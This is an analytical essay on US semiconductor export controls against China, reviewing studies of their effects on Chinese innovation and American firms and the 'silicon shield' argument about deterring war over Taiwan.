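American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues most strongly that export controls increased demand for Chinese chipmaking machines. It says that without the October 2022 controls, Chinese chipmakers would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic machines, and that the controls "added rocket fuel" to toolmakers' attempts to win them over. It predicts that by 2028 new Chinese factories will be able to run with half their machines from domestic firms, even without state support. CSET says more cautiously that controls "almost certainly contributed" to demand. Chinese firms' share of world sales of wafer-polishing machines rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, which is consistent with both accounts.

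Allen responds by citing solar panels and electric cars. Chinese companies became leaders in both without American export controls, and Tesla helped train its Chinese competitors. These cases show that open trade does not reliably keep China dependent. They are weaker evidence about chip factories, because a bad machine at one of hundreds of steps can ruin the wafers, which gives managers more reason to stay with a supplier they trust.

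October 2022 is also a doubtful starting point for measuring the effect of American policy. In 2018 the United States cut off chip sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and Chinese leaders treated this as a warning. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, although no significant controls applied to the company then. If fear of a future ban has the same effect as a ban, comparing the years before and after 2022 will understate the policy's effect. Lifting the controls would not remove that fear.

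### Studies that separate cause from trend

To measure what controls caused, researchers can compare companies that a rule affected with similar companies that it missed:

effect = change at affected companies − change at unaffected companies

The subtraction removes anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a nationwide subsidy. It works only if the two groups would have developed similarly without the controls. For chipmaking, the best evidence would be yearly sales of controlled and uncontrolled machines that are similarly difficult to build, along with the yields that Chinese factories get from them. Chinese companies have little reason to publish such data.

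*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of products with possible military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

Affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by almost 90 per cent, and their imports from all countries by 55 per cent. Their research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products applied for more than four times as many related patents as before.

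This is good evidence that controls make Chinese firms try harder, but patents don't show that the firms built working machines. BIS also dropped some products partly because they mattered less to the military, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The 2007 rule was much narrower than today's controls. A firm that lost one American component could usually still hire American experts and buy foreign machines to develop a substitute.

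Results for the Entity List are less encouraging for China. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares fewer than 150 firms on the list with similar firms that are not. Listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent, but had no clear effect on solvency. The sample includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years, so it may miss those that failed and understate the damage. But the estimates would overstate the damage if listed firms moved business to new companies that the data do not connect to them.

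*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raised firms' research intensity by 16.6 per cent in the following year, with little or negative effect on what the research produced. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise while spending falls. If revenue fell by 58 per cent, as Albertson and colleagues found, spending would be:

0.42 × 1.166 ≈ 0.49 of its earlier level

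The samples and periods differ, so this is only an illustration. Other researchers disagree about innovation at listed firms. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies that found more patents or research, but research using an international patent database found fewer and weaker patents.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research centre, is the most useful study of the whole industry. It uses monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare products under American controls with products and destinations that the controls did not affect. American chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent. American equipment exports showed no clear change, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66 per cent, including increases of 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan.

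Until mid-2024, the controls seem to have sent Chinese buyers mainly to European and Japanese toolmakers. Some of those purchases were stockpiling ahead of Dutch and Japanese restrictions. Bonnet and colleagues also found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production. But older chips make up most of that production, and the researchers could not measure whether the controls held back the most advanced ones. Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory is better evidence that the controls now limit advanced production.

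As for China's future chipmaking capability, the evidence suggests that export controls have sped up Chinese work on etching, deposition and polishing machines, where domestic firms were already fairly close to foreign suppliers. It gives much less reason to expect a Chinese replacement for ASML's lithography machines soon.

### What the controls cost American firms

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared American companies whose Chinese customers went on US restriction lists with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 per cent more than expected, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and the group $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also declined, and they did not find replacement customers within three years.

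A chip company can lose market value without cutting research. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher examined 30 leading chip companies. Those affected by the October 2022 controls raised research spending by 68 per cent over two years, compared with 27 per cent at the others. The AI boom probably explains the difference, since the affected companies sold the products most in demand for data centres. The controls did not stop these companies' research spending from growing, though it might have grown even more with additional Chinese revenue.

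*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break in chip trade with China and estimates that American firms would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion and Chinese firms only $9 billion, or about 12 per cent of the American loss. In this model, most of the benefit goes to America's allies rather than to the Chinese suppliers that Huang worries about. If those allies joined the break, Chinese firms would probably take a larger share.

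Lost Chinese sales also matter less when other customers are waiting. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on world demand for wafers, whichever country makes them. Lost Chinese sales probably matter less to Nvidia too while TSMC's advanced production lines are full, though Nvidia could not easily redirect chips designed only for China, such as the H20.

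Toolmakers have a stronger complaint. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that unusually broad American rules have led Chinese factories to replace American machines with Chinese, Dutch and Japanese ones. Allen, who supports the controls, agrees that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks and few of the benefits. Yet Rhodium Group thinks a middle path is more likely than either consistent enforcement or making deals with Beijing.

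### Whether dependence on Taiwan deters war

Some opponents of a complete split have a different concern. They think that China's dependence on Taiwanese chips gives it a reason not to attack the island. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, and Taiwan's then president, Tsai Ing-wen, used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The argument requires four things to be true:

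1. China gains a great deal from chips made in Taiwan.
2. War would stop their production, even if China won.
3. Beijing gives that loss real weight against its political aims.
4. Beijing expects to keep its access if it keeps the peace.

China probably could not seize TSMC's factories and keep them running. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

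Export controls undermine the expectation of continued access. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that trade restrains a country only while it expects the trade to continue. One of his examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after an American oil embargo. In simplified form, a government chooses peace when:

trade it would lose in a war + other costs of war > expected gains from war

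A ban on chip sales reduces the first term, because a country cannot lose trade it no longer has. In November 2024 TSMC told Chinese customers that it would stop making their AI chips at 7 nm and below, and the US rule of November 2026 extended the limits to many other advanced Chinese designs. Both steps have therefore weakened China's reason for restraint. The technology writer Ben Thompson made a similar argument about the controls in 2025. A war might improve China's relative position in AI, since it would reduce the supply of American accelerators more than the supply from SMIC.

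Supporters of controls can reply that advanced chips are only part of what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Its factories still import most of their machines and depend on Japanese photoresist, and its exporters would lose customers in the countries that joined sanctions. Bloomberg's economists estimated in 2024 that such a war would cut China's output by about 17 per cent in the first year, compared with about 7 per cent for the United States. The estimates depend on many assumptions, but they suggest that China would lose a great deal even if it were already cut off from TSMC's best processes.

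This reply will weaken if China's localisation succeeds. If China made its own scanners and photoresist, it would have less to fear from an embargo, so controls that speed up localisation could reduce deterrence later.

Trade does not guarantee peace. Germany traded heavily with its future enemies before 1914, and Russia sold large amounts of gas to Europe before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But nobody can count the wars that trade prevented. Beijing's claim to Taiwan also long predates TSMC, founded in 1987. Losing access to Taiwanese chips probably weakens China's restraint somewhat, without being the main influence on whether it attacks.

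The shield also depends on the United States, which has more reason to defend Taiwan while it needs the island's chip factories. TSMC's expansion in Arizona will gradually reduce that need, whatever happens to export controls.

### Disagreements about facts and goals

Several of these disputes are about facts. McGuire and Huang disagree about how far behind Chinese chipmaking is, and Allen and American Affairs disagree about whether Chinese factories would have bought as many domestic machines without the controls. Both sides also have to guess how soon AI will change the military balance and how Beijing would respond if Washington offered unrestricted sales.

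Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose controls halve China's computing power until 2032 but give it an independent supply of chipmaking machines in 2035 instead of 2040. Someone who mainly wants to limit Chinese military AI in 2030 would accept that tradeoff. Someone who mainly wants American companies to lead the world market in 2040, or to keep China dependent enough to avoid a war, might reject it.

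In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) accepts that controls can delay China but thinks they cannot secure lasting American leadership. He recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American research. His proposal would address part of Huang's concern about research money but would not restore Nvidia's Chinese sales or China's access to TSMC.
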